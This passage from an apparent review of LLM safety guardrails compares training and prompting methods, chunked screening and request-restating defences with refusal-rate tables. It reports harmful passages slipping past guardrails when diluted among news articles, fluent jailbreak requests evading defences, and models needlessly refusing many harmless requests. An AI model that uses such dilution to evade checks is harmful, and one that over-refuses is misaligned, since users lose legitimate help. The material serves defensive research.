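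A person who thinks again can reread the question and form a new impression of the word "Moses". When a transformer writes out its reasoning, it uses the internal states it computed when it first processed the prompt and doesn't revise them. It can copy a passage into its reasoning, which creates new states for those words and is probably the closest it comes to rereading.

More computation may also fail to help because the model has already recognized the harm and goes wrong at a later step. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary their computation by skipping layers for some tokens. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 produced a readable danger signal at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Running or skipping a single later layer could reverse a refusal even after the signal was present. The signal is weaker evidence of recognition if harmless prompts often produce it too.

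### Training models to reason about safety

Developers can also train models to reason about safety rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a method called deliberative alignment, in which developers give a capable model a request and the relevant safety policies, and the model writes out its reasoning and a response. Developers then train a model to produce similar reasoning and responses from the request alone. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) mentions a later proposal to add maths problems to the training material so that models refuse fewer harmless requests.

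Ri and colleagues tested six training methods and concluded that most of the effect is a trade-off, with fewer harmful replies but more needless refusals. Three of their comparisons show more varied results than this suggests. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safety reasoning, RAPO favours reasoning whose safety analysis matches the level of risk, and STAR1 uses about 1,000 examples of reasoning about written policies. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published rates.

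| Model and training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 69.1% | 44.6% | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, original | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 82.3% | 49.9% | 0.93 | −0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 | −0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR1 | 28.3% | 14.8% | 0.47 | 0.81 |

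ThinkSafe mostly made Qwen3-8B more likely to refuse. RAPO made Olmo much more likely to refuse, but also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. STAR1 made GPT-OSS worse at telling them apart and less likely to refuse. Training can therefore improve sensitivity, although Olmo still refused half of the harmless requests after RAPO. Ri and colleagues chose difficult harmful requests, so the rates would probably be better on ordinary ones.

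*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) isolated the effect of written reasoning on guardrails. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, once to write reasoning before its verdict and once to give the verdict alone. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. When Na had a guardrail write its reasoning again, the usual verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs.

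Na also trained a different kind of model, in which every word can draw on both earlier and later words. It scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation. But it read at most 512 tokens in these tests, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would catch a harmful passage deep inside a long document. Na also suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores.

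Writing out reasoning makes checking slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guardrail that writes a case that a request is safe, then a case that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two. It took 0.664 seconds per request, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guardrail that gave only a verdict.

Researchers have since trained guardrails to do the extra computation in internal states, without writing it out. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that its largest version scored 82.82 on requests, compared with 80.98 for a guardrail that wrote out its reasoning, and took 57 milliseconds instead of 792. In six of nine tests in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a guardrail of this kind scored higher than the written-reasoning model used to train it. If extra computation helps a guardrail,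 it evidently doesn't have to be written out.

### Telling a model to check

The largest improvement came from telling models to do a safety check first. Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate 94 hate passages with no mention of safety, with an instruction to skip any safety check, or with an instruction to do one first. When told to check first, five models produced harmful translations of fewer than 5% of the passages, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%.

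Telling models to skip the check made little difference, except in GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate of harmful translations rose by 23.4 percentage points. Most of the models apparently did little checking by default. When they did check, they acted in line with their judgment of the passage in more than 93.5% of cases. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harmful content but don't always use that ability.

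The experiment only partly supports that conclusion, because every passage was harmful. An instruction to check for safety also signals that the user cares about safety, which could make the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Kamas and colleagues saw a similar rise in false alarms when they asked people only to look for errors. A fair test would have included harmless passages on the same topics, such as a news report about a hate crime. A model that checks first and then refuses would also be of little use to a court that needs an accurate translation of a violent threat.

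She and colleagues tried a narrower instruction, telling guardrails to ignore any retrieved documents and judge only the request or reply. With this instruction, documents changed fewer reply labels in all five guardrails, but fewer request labels in only three. In four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

A larger share of harmful changes can still mean fewer misses if fewer labels change overall. If documents changed 10% of labels and 70% of those changes were for the worse, they would create misses on 7% of requests. If they changed 8% and 80% were for the worse, the figure would be 6.4%. But two guardrails had at least as many changes as before, and the harmful share rose in at least one of them, so that guardrail must have missed more requests because of the documents than it did under the original instructions. Telling a model to ignore text evidently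 doesn't remove that text's influence.

### Judging smaller pieces

Software can instead remove the surrounding text by splitting a document and having a model judge each piece separately. Chu and colleagues tested this on hate passages surrounded by news articles. Guardrails screened each text, either whole or in chunks of up to 300 words, before GPT-5.2 received it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 then produced a harmful translation.

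| Guardrail | Passage alone | With articles, judged whole | With articles, judged in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Splitting the text into chunks restored most of the lost detection, as expected if the articles had diluted the harmful passage. It may not have restored all of it because a chunk could still mix part of the passage with part of an article. These tests again included no harmless documents, so they don't show how many false alarms the splitting caused.

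Ghorbanpour and Fraser did measure false alarms when models judged one sentence at a time. The figures below follow from their published rates.

| Sentences | Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Llama 3 | 89% | 60% | 0.98 | −0.74 |
| Hate speech | Qwen 2.5 | 71% | 31% | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Toxic comments | Llama 3 | 98% | 30% | 2.68 | −0.82 |
| Toxic comments | Qwen 2.5 | 94% | 13% | 2.74 | −0.23 |

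Llama 3 caught more harmful sentences than Qwen 2.5, but only because it flagged sentences more readily. The two models were almost equally good at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones. False alarms add up over a document. If a model wrongly flags 13% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in about 94% of harmless 20-sentence documents. Ordinary prose should cause fewer false alarms than these social media posts, but even a 2% rate would produce at least one in a third of such documents.

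Judging each sentence separately also takes many more calls to the model. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that it ignores how harmful content interacts with the text around it. A quotation in a court ruling may look like a threat without the text that shows who is quoting it.

### Restating the request

A model can also restate a request before it is judged. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that reduces the request to a structured summary, rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and compares the result with the original. If important information has disappeared, the defence treats the request as suspicious. Separately, a model judges the original request directly. The table shows average results for requests written to get around safeguards and for ordinary ones.

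| Defence | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% |
| Restating and comparing | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Judging the original directly | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Both | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | 59.1% |

Restating helped when combined with direct judgment, and the full defence caused far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 2. It added only about 5% to the response time because it ran while the main model was writing its answer. The increase in computation is larger, since each request needs several extra calls to a large model.

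Fluent requests remained the hardest to stop. On the most difficult set, 42.8% succeeded with no defence and 42.3% with restating alone. A coherent request can remain intact when restated, so comparing the two versions reveals no discrepancy. Direct judgment lowered the rate to 32.6%, and combining it with restating lowered it to 24.9%.

Stating the purpose of a request may work better than restating its content. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that guardrails classify requests more accurately after training to describe what the user is trying to do before deciding whether the request is harmful. During training, a separate model gives lower scores to descriptions that make harmful requests sound harmless or harmless requests sound harmful. This should discourage guardrails from flagging more requests across the board. The description is less informative when someone asks for a translation,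 because "the user wants this document in French" is accurate whatever the document contains.
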